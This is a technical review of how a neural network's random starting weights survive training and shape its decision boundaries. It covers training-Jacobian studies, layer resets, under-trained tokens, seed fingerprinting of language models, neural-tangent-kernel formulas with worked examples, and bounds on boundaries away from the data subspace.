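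Two networks can share these bulk directions and still differ, because the seed sets each network's position along them. In the two-weight example, both models have the same frozen direction, (1, −2). Model A starts at 0.3 along it and model B at −0.38, and both are still there after training. The digit networks have roughly 3,000 such directions, with a different random position along each. Two networks trained from different seeds can therefore respond differently to white noise even though their bulk directions are nearly the same. Belrose and Scherlis did not compare the labels the two networks give.

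They also restricted training to chosen parts of weight space. Outside the bulk, the network learned about as well as it did without restrictions. Inside the bulk, it made no progress until they allowed around 4,000 directions, which is most of the space.

Some theory is consistent with this. *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (2026) proves that, when the starting weights are small, the first gradient for the first layer has approximately rank K, where K is the number of outputs. With ten classes, the first step would then change a large weight matrix in only about ten independent directions. The proof requires smooth activation functions, so it does not cover ReLU networks. Later gradients can also add more directions.

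All of this evidence comes from very small networks. The largest that Belrose and Scherlis tried was LeNet-5, a 1998 convolutional network that they updated with ReLU units. Its 61,706 weights give a training Jacobian with 3.8 billion entries. After three passes through MNIST with Adam, most of the Jacobian's singular values were again very close to 1. Computing them took hundreds of processor-days, and Belrose and Scherlis did not obtain the corresponding directions. So nobody knows whether changes to LeNet-5's starting weights kept their direction through training, or how they affected its predictions. No replication on a larger network seems to have appeared.

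### A letter drawn into the weights

An older approach is to compare each weight before and after training. In *Effect of the initial configuration of weights on the training and function*, Jesus, Antunes and colleagues (2020) made this comparison visible by drawing the letter "a" into the matrix of weights between a network's two hidden layers. They set every weight outside the letter's outline to zero, then trained the network with plain gradient descent on random batches of images of handwritten symbols in 369 classes.

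With 512 units in each hidden layer, the letter marked in the starting weights was still clearly visible after 1,000 passes through the data. Marked and unmarked networks reached about the same loss, so the letter did not harm training. With 256 units the letter faded, and it disappeared when the loss jumped late in training. Jesus and colleagues placed the boundary between stable and unstable training on this dataset at about 300 units. Very narrow networks never diverged, but they learned poorly and moved far from their starting weights. Width therefore affected how much of the starting weights survived partly by affecting whether training worked.

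In the wide network, the most common final value of a weight was its starting value. Weights that began large tended to grow further in the same direction. Jesus and colleagues suggest that these weights happened to be slightly useful from the start, so training kept strengthening them.

A visible letter is weaker evidence about the network's function than it seems, because small changes to individual weights can replace most of what a unit computes if their effects add up. In a layer of this size, the starting weights have a standard deviation of about 0.044, so if all 512 inputs to a unit equal 1, their weighted sum starts with a standard deviation of 1. If training then raised every weight by 0.01, the letter would hardly change, but the sum would rise by 5.12, about five times its typical starting size.

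### Putting trained layers back to their start

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, tested the function more directly. After training a network, they reset one layer to its exact starting weights, left the other layers as trained, and measured the test error. For comparison, they filled the layer with new random weights from the same distribution.

In a network with three hidden layers of 256 units, trained on MNIST, resetting the first layer to its starting weights ruined the predictions. Any one of the later layers could be reset with little loss of accuracy. But replacing any layer's weights with new random ones reduced accuracy to chance. The other layers had evidently adapted to the particular random values that the later layers started with, so the trained network depended on those values even when classifying ordinary test images.

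The distance a layer's weights had moved during training did not predict whether the layer would tolerate being reset to its starting weights. Later layers tolerated a reset better in wider networks, and less well on CIFAR-10 than on the easier MNIST.

The result is harder to interpret for residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to a copy of its input. Many blocks there tolerated fresh random weights as well as their old ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the copied input dominates, so the block's own weights matter little. They also trained networks in which most blocks stayed at their starting weights throughout, and others without those blocks. The test errors, in per cent, were:

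| Network and dataset | Normal training | One block reset (average) | Blocks never trained | Blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.40 | 9.77 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.54 | 8.74 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.74 | 38.54 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.74 | 32.42 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs than CIFAR-10, the deeper network did better with random, untrained blocks than without them, so the random weights were useful. On CIFAR-10, including the untrained blocks made almost no difference. The shallower network did worse with the untrained blocks than without them on both datasets.

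Although each tolerant layer could be reset to its starting weights on its own, resetting all of them together generally ruined the network. Resetting a well-chosen half of them together sometimes worked. A trained network is therefore not simply a few trained layers combined with many that keep their random starting weights.

These experiments from 2019 and 2020 used conditions that help starting weights survive. Zhang and colleagues left out weight decay in their main runs, and Jesus and colleagues minimised a loss with no penalty on large weights. The pattern across layers was still pronounced when Zhang and colleagues added weight decay, but neither experiment provides much evidence about a language model trained on trillions of tokens.

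### Tokens missing from the training text

In a language model, training may barely change the weights that represent tokens that rarely or never appear in the training text. Such tokens exist because developers usually choose a model's list of tokens using a different, smaller body of text from the one they train it on. One of them, " SolidGoldMagikarp", became known for the strange replies models gave to prompts containing it.

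In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched a wide range of models for tokens unseen in training. In an input embedding table separate from the output table, an unseen token's vector stays where it started or shrinks under weight decay. In a table used to score the next token, the vectors of unseen tokens all move in a similar direction, whatever their starting values.

Land and Bartolo used these patterns to find suspects. For models with separate tables they looked for unusually short input vectors, and for the others they looked for vectors close in direction to those of tokens known to be unused. They then gave each model repetitive prompts that make it very likely to produce a normal token again, and counted a suspect as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1%. They tested the most suspicious 2% of each model's tokens, leaving out some that their prompts could not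 handle:

| Model | Tokens on the list | Suspects tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |

GPT-J uses GPT-2's token list but has about three times as many confirmed tokens. Land and Bartolo attribute this to GPT-J's training text, which probably differs more than GPT-2's from the text used to build the list. The training text of OLMo v1.7 is public, so they could compare their measures with actual token counts. The two correlated strongly, from the rarest tokens to the most common.

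These counts show that the tokens received little training, but not that their starting vectors survived. Land and Bartolo examined finished models and did not compare the vectors with their starting values. The starting vectors are most likely to survive in models with a separate input table that is exempt from weight decay. Two such models trained from different seeds could easily behave differently on a token that neither saw in training.

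Under-trained tokens can also help identify a model, as *UTF* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes. But which tokens are under-trained depends on the token list and the training text, which are the same for two models that differ only in their seed.

### Recognising the seed of a language model

*SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that does distinguish seeds, by comparing models' outputs on random inputs rather than their weights. The test relies on biases that a language model has before training. Given 10,000 sequences of random tokens, an untrained model predicted certain tokens far more often than chance would allow, and changing the seed changed which tokens these were.

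Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, trace this preference to two parts of the transformer. A ReLU-like unit produces mostly positive outputs, so even unrelated inputs end up with something in common. They prove that two independent random inputs have an average cosine similarity of 1/π, about 0.32, after one simplified layer with ReLU units, where 0 would mean unrelated and 1 would mean identical in direction. Attention, which mixes the vectors of different tokens, then averages away what differs and keeps what they share. If it averages T tokens evenly, the similarity between two sequences becomes

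T / (T + π − 1),

which is about 0.98 for 128 tokens. The random weights determine the shared direction, and the tokens whose output vectors lie closest to it get the highest scores. In one untrained model with 1.2 billion weights, a single token out of roughly 50,000 was the top prediction for 10.2% of random sequences. The effect was far weaker in a small model of the Llama 2 type, where the favourite never exceeded 0.09%.

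Training changes these preferences almost completely, so counting favourite tokens no longer identifies the seed. Tong and colleagues instead select output positions with unusually low average values in both models they are comparing. For each position, they rank thousands of random inputs by the value each model gives and calculate how well the two rankings agree. If the agreement is consistently higher than between two tables of random numbers, they conclude that the models share an origin.

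Four 12-layer models were trained on the same text, about 10 billion tokens, in the same order, and differed only in their starting weights. Each trained model matched its own untrained version, with p-values (the probability of a result at least this strong if the models were unrelated) between 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 0.007. Comparisons between a trained model and the starting weights of a different one all gave p-values above 0.03. Since the data order was fixed, the match must come from the starting weights.

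The trace is extremely faint, with an average rank correlation of about 0.006 between a trained model and its untrained start. If this is the Kendall correlation that their test uses, the trained and untrained models agree about 50.3% of the time on which of two random inputs makes a given token more probable. Unrelated models would agree 50% of the time. In the version published at a 2026 conference, Tong and colleagues describe the remaining preferences as weak in magnitude. Thousands of inputs are enough to detect them, but knowing the untrained model would be almost useless for predicting the trained model's output on any one input.

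The correlation leveled off during training instead of fading to zero, which suggests that some of it is permanent. Li, Tong and colleagues also found that a model correlated slightly more with its own start than with models from another seed, though the two sets of correlations overlapped.

Tong and colleagues also applied the test to models with 7 billion weights. The test linked Llama 2 to models that others had made by training it further, including one trained on another 500 billion tokens. This is weak evidence about random initialisation, because those models started from weights that were already fully trained. The evidence that a trace of the random start survives comes from the small models and four seeds.

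Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, report that a model can be identified from the text it writes, even among models that had the same training data and differed only in their random seed. They compare trained models with one another, whereas *SeedPrints* compares a trained model with the same model before training. Their result therefore does not show that the starting weights survive, because training can amplify a small early difference until two models write differently, even if nothing recognisable remains of either start.

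## How the untrained network's output carries over into the trained one

Starting weights affect the decision boundary only through the function the network computes. For very wide networks, one can calculate how much of the initial function f₀ remains in the trained function at any input without tracking the weights. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) derived this result for the squared loss in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*.

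### From one gradient step to a trained network

Take a single training example x′ on which the network's output is too high by r. Gradient descent moves each weight w by −η · r · ∂f(x′)/∂w. Those movements also change the output at any other input x, by approximately −η · r · K(x, x′), where

K(x, x′) = Σ ∂f(x)/∂w · ∂f(x′)/∂w,

and the sum runs over all the weights. This K is the neural tangent kernel. If K(x, x′) is large, a step that corrects the output at x′ also moves the output at x a long way. If it is zero, the step leaves the output at x alone. In a linear model the kernel is simply the dot product x·x′. It is zero for (2, 1) and (1, −2), which is why training never changed the output on (1, −2) in the two-weight example.

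In most networks the kernel changes as the weights move. Lee and colleagues prove that this change vanishes as the layers get wider. In a network of width n, each weight has to move only slightly to fit the data, because so many weights contribute to the output. Over the whole of training, the kernel changes by an amount of order 1/√n, and the output stays equally close to the linear approximation

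f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + Σ ∂f₀(x)/∂w · (w − w₀),

where w₀ is a weight's starting value. This is the lazy regime. The proof assumes a fixed training set, a small enough step size, a kernel that tells all the training inputs apart, and inputs of length at most 1.

Once the kernel is constant, it is easy to add up all the steps. Let X be the training inputs and y their targets. K(X, X) is the table of kernel values between every pair of training inputs, and K(x, X) is the row of values between x and each of them. With very small steps, the errors on the training set shrink as exp(−ηK(X, X)t). Adding up their effect on x over unlimited time gives

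f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)).

The last bracket contains the difference between each target and the untrained network's output. K(X, X)⁻¹ accounts for similarity between training examples, so that two nearly identical examples do not correct the same error twice. K(x, X) then determines how much each correction changes the output at x. The formula returns exactly the target at a training input, and f₀(x) wherever every entry of K(x, X) is zero.

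We can check the formula on the two-weight model. From start A, the model's output on (3, −1) was 2 before training. The kernel between (3, −1) and the training input (2, 1) is 5, the kernel of (2, 1) with itself is also 5, and the shortfall was 0.5. The formula gives 2 + 5/5 × 0.5 = 2.5, which matches the value found earlier.

### Two seeds and one training point

Suppose the kernel is exp(−(x − x′)²/2) and the only training example is x = 0 with target 1. Positive outputs mean label B and negative ones label A. Two seeds give these results:

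| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel value with the training point | 1 | 0.607 | 0.0003 |
| First seed, before training | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| First seed, after training | 1 | 0.39 | −0.50 |
| Second seed, before training | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Second seed, after training | 1 | 0.89 | 0.40 |

Before training, the first network's output at the training point is 0.8 below the target, so training raises its output at x = 1 to −0.1 + 0.607 × 0.8 = 0.39. The second network's output starts 1.3 below the target, and its output at x = 1 ends at 0.89. The two networks gave x = 1 opposite labels before training and now give it the same label. At x = 4, training changed both outputs by less than 0.0005, and the networks still give opposite labels. Katzir and Elovici's claim that the initial weights alone fix the boundary is almost literally true there.

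Although the labels agree at x = 1, the outputs there still differ by 0.5. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, separate the two sources of the output by rearranging the formula:

f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y + [ f₀(x) − K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ f₀(X) ].

The first term comes from the data and is the same for every seed, with a value of 0.61 at x = 1. The bracket is what remains of the initial function, and at x = 1 it is −0.22 for the first seed and 0.28 for the second. The part subtracted inside the bracket is the function that training would produce if the initial function were zero and the targets were f₀(X). Training therefore removes the part of f₀ that it could reconstruct from f₀'s values at the training inputs and leaves the rest.

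### The spread over many seeds

The output of a very wide untrained network is a sum of many small random contributions. By the central limit theorem, its values at any input follow a Gaussian distribution over seeds, with mean zero. The trained output is a linear function of those values, so it is Gaussian too. In the example, if s² is the variance before training, the variance afterwards is

s² · (1 − K(x, 0)²).

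This simple form assumes that the initial outputs at two inputs are correlated in proportion to their kernel value. Lee and colleagues show that this holds when only the last layer learns. When all layers learn, the calculation uses two different kernels, one for the initial outputs and one for training. With s = 0.4, the simple form gives:

| Input | Average output | Standard deviation over seeds | Chance that two seeds give different labels |
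|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 46% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 50% |

Before training, the chance of disagreement was 50% everywhere. Making the initial function ten times smaller would cut the disagreement after training from 46% to less than 0.1% at x = 2, but only from 50% to 48% at x = 3. Shrinking the initial function helps much less where the data have almost no influence on the output, because even a tiny initial function is large enough to determine the label there.

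Lee and colleagues tested the full formula on 100 networks that differed in their starting weights. Each had three hidden layers of 8,192 units and learned from 128 examples. They measured the outputs along a straight line between two training inputs from different classes, which a boundary has to cross. The mean and spread of the outputs across the networks stayed close to the predicted values throughout training. The approximation also worked for a residual network with 1,024 channels per layer, trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images under the squared loss. The error grew with the number of training examples and shrank with width.

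The formula gives the spread without training many networks, so researchers have used it to estimate how uncertain a prediction is. *TULiP* (2025) bounds how much a change to the initial function can alter the trained output, and uses this bound to approximate the variance over random starts. *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (2025) uses the Gaussian result to estimate, with a single model, the uncertainty of an ensemble (a group of networks trained from different seeds). These estimates measure how much a prediction depends on the starting weights, not how likely it is to be wrong. Lee and colleagues found that the spread after gradient descent generally does not match the Bayesian answer for any model of the data.

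*A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (2025) extends the result to regularised training. A penalty of strength β changes K(X, X)⁻¹ in the formula to (K(X, X) + βI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. With β = 1, the output at the example's training point gets only half of its correction, so the seeds now differ even there, with outputs of 0.6 for the first and 0.35 for the second. At x = 4 the outputs remain −0.5 and 0.4, because this penalty, unlike ordinary weight decay, does not shrink f₀(x).

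### Local kernels and the ReLU kernel

The kernel in the example is local, because it depends only on the distance between two inputs and quickly falls to zero. The kernel of a ReLU network behaves differently. According to the formulas in Lee and colleagues, a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases has a kernel proportional to

|x| · |x′| · (sin θ + 2(π − θ) cos θ),

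where |x| is the length of x and θ is the angle between the two inputs. For inputs of fixed length, the kernel at 45 degrees is 64% of its value at zero degrees. At 90 degrees it is 16%, and at 180 degrees it is zero.

This kernel and the initial function both scale with the length of the input, so doubling x doubles f₀(x), K(x, X) and the trained output. If the network learns to output 1 on a single training input x₁, it will output 2 on 2x₁ and 100 on 100x₁, whatever its seed. Unlike with the local kernel, then, distance from the data is not enough to make the label depend on the seed.

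How much training on x₁ changes the output at another input depends on that input's direction relative to x₁. A ReLU unit without a bias cannot be active on both x₁ and −x₁, so training on x₁ leaves the output at −x₁ at its initial value. For an input at right angles to x₁, a linear model's output would not change at all, but the ReLU network's output changes by 16% of the correction at x₁ if the two inputs are equally long. Biases and additional layers change these numbers, but they do not make the kernel local.

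### Gaps between training points

The formula does not make it obvious what shape the correction takes between two training points. Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, work this out for a network with a single input and one wide hidden layer of ReLU units. They prove that the trained function is within order 1/√n of the function g that fits the data and makes

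∫ (g″(x) − f₀″(x))² / ζ(x) dx

as small as possible. The second derivative g″ measures how sharply a curve bends. Among all the corrections g − f₀ that would fit the data, gradient descent therefore finds the one that bends least, with ζ(x) setting how much a bend counts at each input.

The distribution of the starting weights determines the function ζ. Each hidden unit has a kink at the input where it switches on, and ζ(x) is large where many units with large weights have their kinks. If the weights and biases are uniformly distributed and the biases cover a wide enough range, ζ is constant over the data. The correction is then a natural cubic spline, the smooth curve formed by a thin strip of wood bent through a set of points. If the weights and biases are Gaussian with equal variances, ζ is proportional to 1/(1 + x²)², and a bend at x = 2 counts 25 times as much as the same bend at x =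 0.

Random initialisation therefore affects the trained function in two ways. The distribution from which the starting weights are drawn determines how the network fills gaps in the training data, and this effect is the same for every seed. The particular weights drawn affect the trained function through f₀, the untrained network's output, which is why results differ between seeds. Changing the distribution may move the decision boundary in the same direction for all seeds, and comparing seeds from a single distribution would not reveal that shift.

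In the earlier toy problem, the training inputs −2 and −1 have label A, now with target −1, and 1 and 2 have label B, with target 1. If the initial function is zero and ζ is constant, the spline in the gap is 1.25x − 0.25x³, and the boundary is at 0. If a seed's initial function is instead a small tent over the gap, rising from zero at −1 to 0.3 at 0 and returning to zero at 1, it causes no error at the four training inputs because it is zero there. Training therefore leaves the tent unchanged, and it moves the boundary to about −0.19. A seed with the same tent upside down has its boundary at about 0.19, so the two networks disagree on roughly a fifth of the gap.

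If the initial function f₀ is a straight line instead, none of it remains after training, because the spline through its values at the training inputs is the same line. In a gap between training inputs, only the bending that those values do not capture remains. Zhang, Xu and colleagues describe this in terms of frequency. Training removes the slow variation in f₀, which shows up at the training inputs, so mainly rapid variation remains. Adding training points inside the gap reduces this remainder.

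Jin and Montúfar's theorem applies only between the outermost training points. It also requires subtracting a suitable straight line from the targets before training, although they argue that the result holds approximately without this step. Stopping training early gives a smoothing spline, which bends less but fits the training points less closely. For networks with several inputs and a suitable initialisation, the correction is a linear function plus a sum of terms λⱼ|x − xⱼ|³, one for each training point xⱼ. These terms do not fade with distance, so this correction is not local either.

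### A start at zero

The initial function does not have to differ between seeds. Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose antisymmetric initialisation, which combines two copies of a network h with separate weights θ and θ′:

f(x) = (h(x, θ) − h(x, θ′)) / √2.

Both copies start with the same random weights, so their outputs cancel and f₀ is zero for every input. Each copy contributes half of the original kernel, so the total is unchanged. The copies diverge during training because a step that raises f raises one copy's output and lowers the other's.

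In the limit of infinite width, the kernel is also the same for every seed. The trained function is then K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y, which has no random term. In the one-point example, the trained network would output 0.61 at x = 1 and 0.0003 at x = 4 for every seed, so it would always label x = 4 as B. Some other networks that fit the training point output a negative value at x = 4, but gradient descent from zero output never produces them. An input in an unconstrained region can therefore get the same label for every seed.

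This also undermines Katzir and Elovici's inference that leftover weights make the boundary random. In the lazy regime, all the weights stay close to their starting values, including those that determine the output on the training data. Yet with antisymmetric initialisation, the random draw of starting weights does not affect the boundary anywhere.

The agreement at x = 4 would be fragile in a real network, however, because at finite width the kernel also differs between seeds, typically by an amount of order 1/√n. With 10,000 units that is around 0.01, far more than the 0.0003 on which the label at x = 4 depends. Setting f₀ to zero removes the largest source of differences between seeds in a wide lazy network, but the smaller differences in the kernel can still change the label where the data have almost no influence.

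Zhang, Xu and colleagues checked their decomposition on a network with two hidden layers of 5,000 units, trained on ten points from a sine curve. The decomposition accurately predicted the output between the points, where the ordinary network fluctuated and the antisymmetric one gave a flatter curve. It also predicted the trained outputs well for a network with a hidden layer of 100,000 units, trained on 400 examples from a dataset of Boston house prices. On that dataset, the antisymmetric network had a much lower test error than the ordinary one.

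These experiments exaggerate the size of the effect because the starting weights were ten times the usual size for the sine curve and five times for the house prices. In a ReLU network these factors multiply across layers, so the initial functions were roughly 1,000 and 25 times larger than normal. The experiments are good evidence that the decomposition is right, but they provide little evidence about how much of f₀ remains under an ordinary training setup.

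The theory behind the decomposition covers many regression losses. It does not cover cross-entropy, the many-label version of the logistic loss, because the outputs keep growing, which eventually moves the weights far from their starting values. Zhang, Xu and colleagues did test antisymmetric initialisation on an MNIST classifier with four hidden layers of 400 units, trained with cross-entropy and Adam. It learned faster than the same classifier with ordinary initialisation and passed 90% accuracy on both training and test images after one pass through the data. They did not compare predicted labels between seeds.

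### Networks that learn features

In the lazy regime, the hidden layers keep computing nearly the same features as before training. Whether a wide network ends up in this regime depends on how its starting weights and learning rates change with width. *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) explains that training with a standard recipe, such as He initialisation and one learning rate for all layers, becomes unstable as width grows. Shrinking the learning rate in proportion to 1/width restores stability but keeps the features close to their initial state. Yang and Hu's maximal update parameterisation (μP) avoids this trade-off by scaling each layer's starting weights and learning rate separately, so that the features change substantially at every width.

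Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, describe both regimes with a single number γ. For a last hidden layer of N units, they write the output as

f(x) = (1/(γN)) Σ wᵢ φ(hᵢ(x)),

where φ(hᵢ(x)) is the output of unit i and wᵢ its outgoing weight. Before training, the N terms are random and partly cancel, so their sum has a size of about √N and f₀ has a size of about 1/(γ√N). In the lazy regime γ shrinks as 1/√N, which cancels the √N and keeps f₀ equally large at every width. If γ is fixed instead, the network learns features, f₀ shrinks as 1/√N, and its variance over seeds falls as 1/N.

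The kernel also varies between seeds, and feature learning changes it during training, so a small f₀ does not by itself guarantee that the trained outputs agree. Bordelon and Pehlevan calculate how these variations affect one another and find that, to a first approximation, the variance of the trained output between seeds is also proportional to 1/N. Their derivation has the level of rigour usual in physics but is not a full mathematical proof.

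In simulations, 1,000 networks with a single hidden layer of 256 units were each trained on one example. The variance in their outputs on that example fell to zero as the networks fitted it. On a test input at an angle of 60 degrees to the example, the variance grew during training and then levelled off, at a lower value in networks with a larger γ. Feature learning therefore reduced, but did not eliminate, the differences between seeds on an input whose output the training data did not determine.

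The 1/N law has limits. In a two-layer linear network of width N trained on P examples, the variance on those examples is closer to P/N, and the approximation fails when P is comparable to N. In deeper linear networks, stronger feature learning can temporarily increase the variance during training. Bordelon and Pehlevan also trained eight convolutional networks of each width on CIFAR-10. The wider networks had lower variance at the same stage of fitting the data.

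For decision boundaries, the standard deviation of the outputs matters more than the variance, and it falls only as 1/√N, so halving it takes a network four times as wide. Two seeds disagree mostly on inputs where the average output is closer to zero than one standard deviation, so halving the standard deviation should also roughly halve the width of the strip of disagreement around a typical boundary. Where the average output stays close to zero over a large region, as it did beyond x = 3 in the one-point example, the network may have to be far wider before seeds agree.

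*Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) cites a theorem by Yang and Hu that, under μP, a network's output at each training step converges to a fixed value as its width goes to infinity. Infinitely wide networks trained under μP on the same data in the same order would therefore all have the same boundary, even though their starting weights are random and no one has paired two copies so that their initial outputs cancel.

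How far the formula for f₀ can be trusted depends on which of the two limits better describes real networks. In 2019 Lee and colleagues thought that a surprising number of realistic networks might be in the lazy regime, and saw the layer-reset experiments of Zhang, Bengio and Singer as consistent with this. Later evidence mostly favours the μP limit. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) reviews work showing that finite networks depart from the lazy limit after only a few steps, particularly with cross-entropy, whereas the μP limit describes finite μP networks well over long training. The formula is therefore best read as an exact account of one mechanism, not as a way to calculate how much of f₀ remains in a modern classifier or language model.

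*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, 2023) tested how wide a network has to be before it behaves like the μP limit. The study trained networks of different widths on mostly fresh data and compared their average losses and their outputs on individual test inputs. A width of 128 was enough on CIFAR-5m, a set of five million small images, but the width had to be about 512 on ImageNet and about 4,000 for transformers trained on Wikipedia text. Engineers use all of these widths in practice.

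The variance of the output across initialisation seeds was inversely proportional to width, as the theory predicts, and averaging several networks removed it. However, this variance was not the main problem in narrow networks. An average of many narrow networks still performed worse than one wide network, so narrow networks share errors that do not depend on their seeds. Two narrow networks can therefore agree on a label and both be wrong because of their width.

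Networks of different widths agreed less as training went on, and on the harder tasks the differences grew steadily. Repeated passes over the same data increased these differences. When Vyas and colleagues replaced half of the training labels with noise and trained for many passes, the variance between seeds was much larger than with clean labels. The test inputs in all these experiments came from the same sources as the training data, so the results do not show how quickly networks with different seeds come to agree on inputs that the training data do not constrain.

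## The boundary in directions along which the training data do not vary

The formula for wide networks is exact only in the limit of infinite width. Melamed and colleagues prove results without this limit for directions orthogonal to the data subspace, because training leaves the first-layer weights along those directions exactly at their starting values. They calculate how steeply a trained network's output changes as an input leaves the data subspace, and how far the input must move before its label flips.

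The network is the one used earlier, N(x) = Σ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ·x), with d inputs and m hidden units. The training inputs lie in a subspace of dimension d − ℓ, which leaves ℓ orthogonal directions in which they do not vary. The incoming weights are initially Gaussian with variance 1/d, half of what He and colleagues recommend. Each outgoing weight uᵢ is randomly either 1/√m or −1/√m. Training uses the logistic loss and plain gradient descent, and changes only the incoming weights. The theorems allow any number of training examples, in any arrangement within the subspace.

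### How steep the output is away from the data

Near an input x₀ that lies in the data subspace and activates k of the m units, the network is linear, and its slope is the sum of uᵢwᵢ over the active units. The part of this slope orthogonal to the data subspace is the same sum with each wᵢ replaced by its frozen component. Each frozen component has ℓ random coordinates with variance 1/d. Multiplying by uᵢ divides this variance by m, and summing over k units multiplies it by k, so the squared length of the orthogonal part is kℓ/(md) on average.

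This treats the frozen components of the active units as fresh random draws, even though the network has been through training. The step is valid because the frozen components affect neither the training nor which units are active on x₀. Melamed and colleagues conclude that the orthogonal slope has a length of at least

√(kℓ / (2md))

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the starting weights. The bound depends on the share of units that are active, k/m, and on the share of directions that are orthogonal to the data, ℓ/d.

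MNIST images have 784 pixels, and Melamed and colleagues find that 153 dimensions hold 95% of their variance. If the images lay exactly in those 153 dimensions and half the units were active, the bound would be about 0.45 and the typical slope about 0.63. For CIFAR-10, where 216 of 3,072 dimensions hold 95% of the variance, the bound would be 0.48 under the same assumptions.

Real images vary a little in the remaining dimensions, so the weights there receive a weak training signal instead of none. The assumption holds exactly for the 65 pixels that are always zero, and the bound for those pixels alone is 0.14.

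Suppose a network with a slope of 0.63 outputs 5 on an input whose 784 coordinates are all about 1 in size. If the slope stayed constant, a shift of about 8 in the steepest orthogonal direction would bring the output to zero. That is more than a quarter of the input's length, which is √784 = 28. For a typical ImageNet classifier, which has 150,528 inputs, the shift would be about 7 and the input's length 388. The shift is therefore small relative to the input's length mainly when the input has very many dimensions.

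### A shift that flips the label

A steep slope does not guarantee a nearby boundary, because the slope can change as units switch on and off along the way. Melamed and colleagues therefore construct a specific shift and prove that it flips the label. For an input with a positive output, they add up the frozen components of all units with negative outgoing weights, subtract those of all units with positive outgoing weights, and move the input in the resulting direction. This lowers the output by raising the sums of the units with negative outgoing weights and reducing the sums of the others. For an input with a negative output, they move the opposite way. Apart from this reversal, the direction is the same for every input in the data subspace, and only the length of the shift varies.

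The proof needs each unit to respond in the intended way. A unit's own frozen component contributes about ℓ/d to its response, while the other m − 1 units add random interference of about √(ℓm)/d. To keep the interference small enough for every unit at once, the theorem requires

ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d).

With d = 784 and ℓ = 631, this condition allows at most three hidden units, since three units require ℓ ≥ 567 and four require ℓ ≥ 906. With the CIFAR-10 figures, it allows up to eight. Melamed and colleagues call the condition a technical limitation of their proof. That seems right, because a wide network needs only most of its units to respond as intended. In their experiments, the boundary also runs close to the data in networks of 100 to 4,000 units with a single orthogonal direction, a setting far from meeting the condition.

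The guaranteed length is loose as well. The theorem bounds the shift by

8√2 · N(x₀) · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ),

where N(x₀) stands for the size of the output and k′ is the number of active units that pull against its sign. With k′ = 1 and m = 3 at MNIST's size, the bound is about 38 times the output. For an output of 5, that is almost seven times the length of the input. The theorem does establish how the distance scales: if the shares k′/m and ℓ/d stay fixed, the shift needed is at most proportional to the output, however many dimensions the input has. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) derives a similar rate in a different theoretical setting, and a shorter shift for some values of its parameters.

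### What this implies for two seeds

Melamed and colleagues do not compare seeds, but their formulas imply that two seeds give orthogonal slopes in independent random directions, because the orthogonal slope consists entirely of frozen components. In 631 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two such directions is typically about 0.04, so the shift of 8 that lowers the first network's output by 5 would change the second network's output by only about 0.2. The two networks can agree everywhere in the data subspace and still both have a boundary close to the same input, in different directions.

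For the same reason, the two networks will rarely disagree on an input moved off the subspace in a random direction. A random orthogonal shift of length 8 also changes each output by only about 0.2. Making the networks disagree at this distance requires a shift chosen to change the output of one of them.

Katzir and Elovici's claim is therefore partly right here. The leftover starting weights determine the direction in which the boundary is closest. The distance to the boundary is roughly N(x₀) divided by the slope, and training determines N(x₀).

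In this setup, widening the network does not reduce the effect, because the slope depends on the share of active units, not their number. This follows from the outgoing weights having size 1/√m, which puts a wide network in the lazy regime. Under the feature-learning scaling of Bordelon and Pehlevan, the orthogonal slope shrinks as 1/√m, as does the initial function. Very wide networks with this scaling should therefore assign the same class to a point at any fixed distance from the data subspace, unless their average output there is close to zero.

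### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

Melamed and colleagues show that if the incoming weights start with standard deviation β, the orthogonal slope is at most β√(2kℓ/m), with the same high probability as before. For the standard β = 1/√d, this upper bound is exactly twice the lower bound. Reducing β to 1/(d√2) brings the slope below 1/√d. For inputs the size of MNIST images, those starting weights are about 40 times smaller than usual, and bringing an output of 1 to zero would take a shift about as long as the input itself.

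Weight decay affects the same quantity by shrinking the frozen components. To get the slope below 1/√d, it must leave no more than 1/√(2d) of the starting component, which is 2.5% for MNIST-sized inputs. The recipe worked out earlier leaves 5% and would narrowly miss this limit, while the pretraining run of 170,000 steps would meet it.

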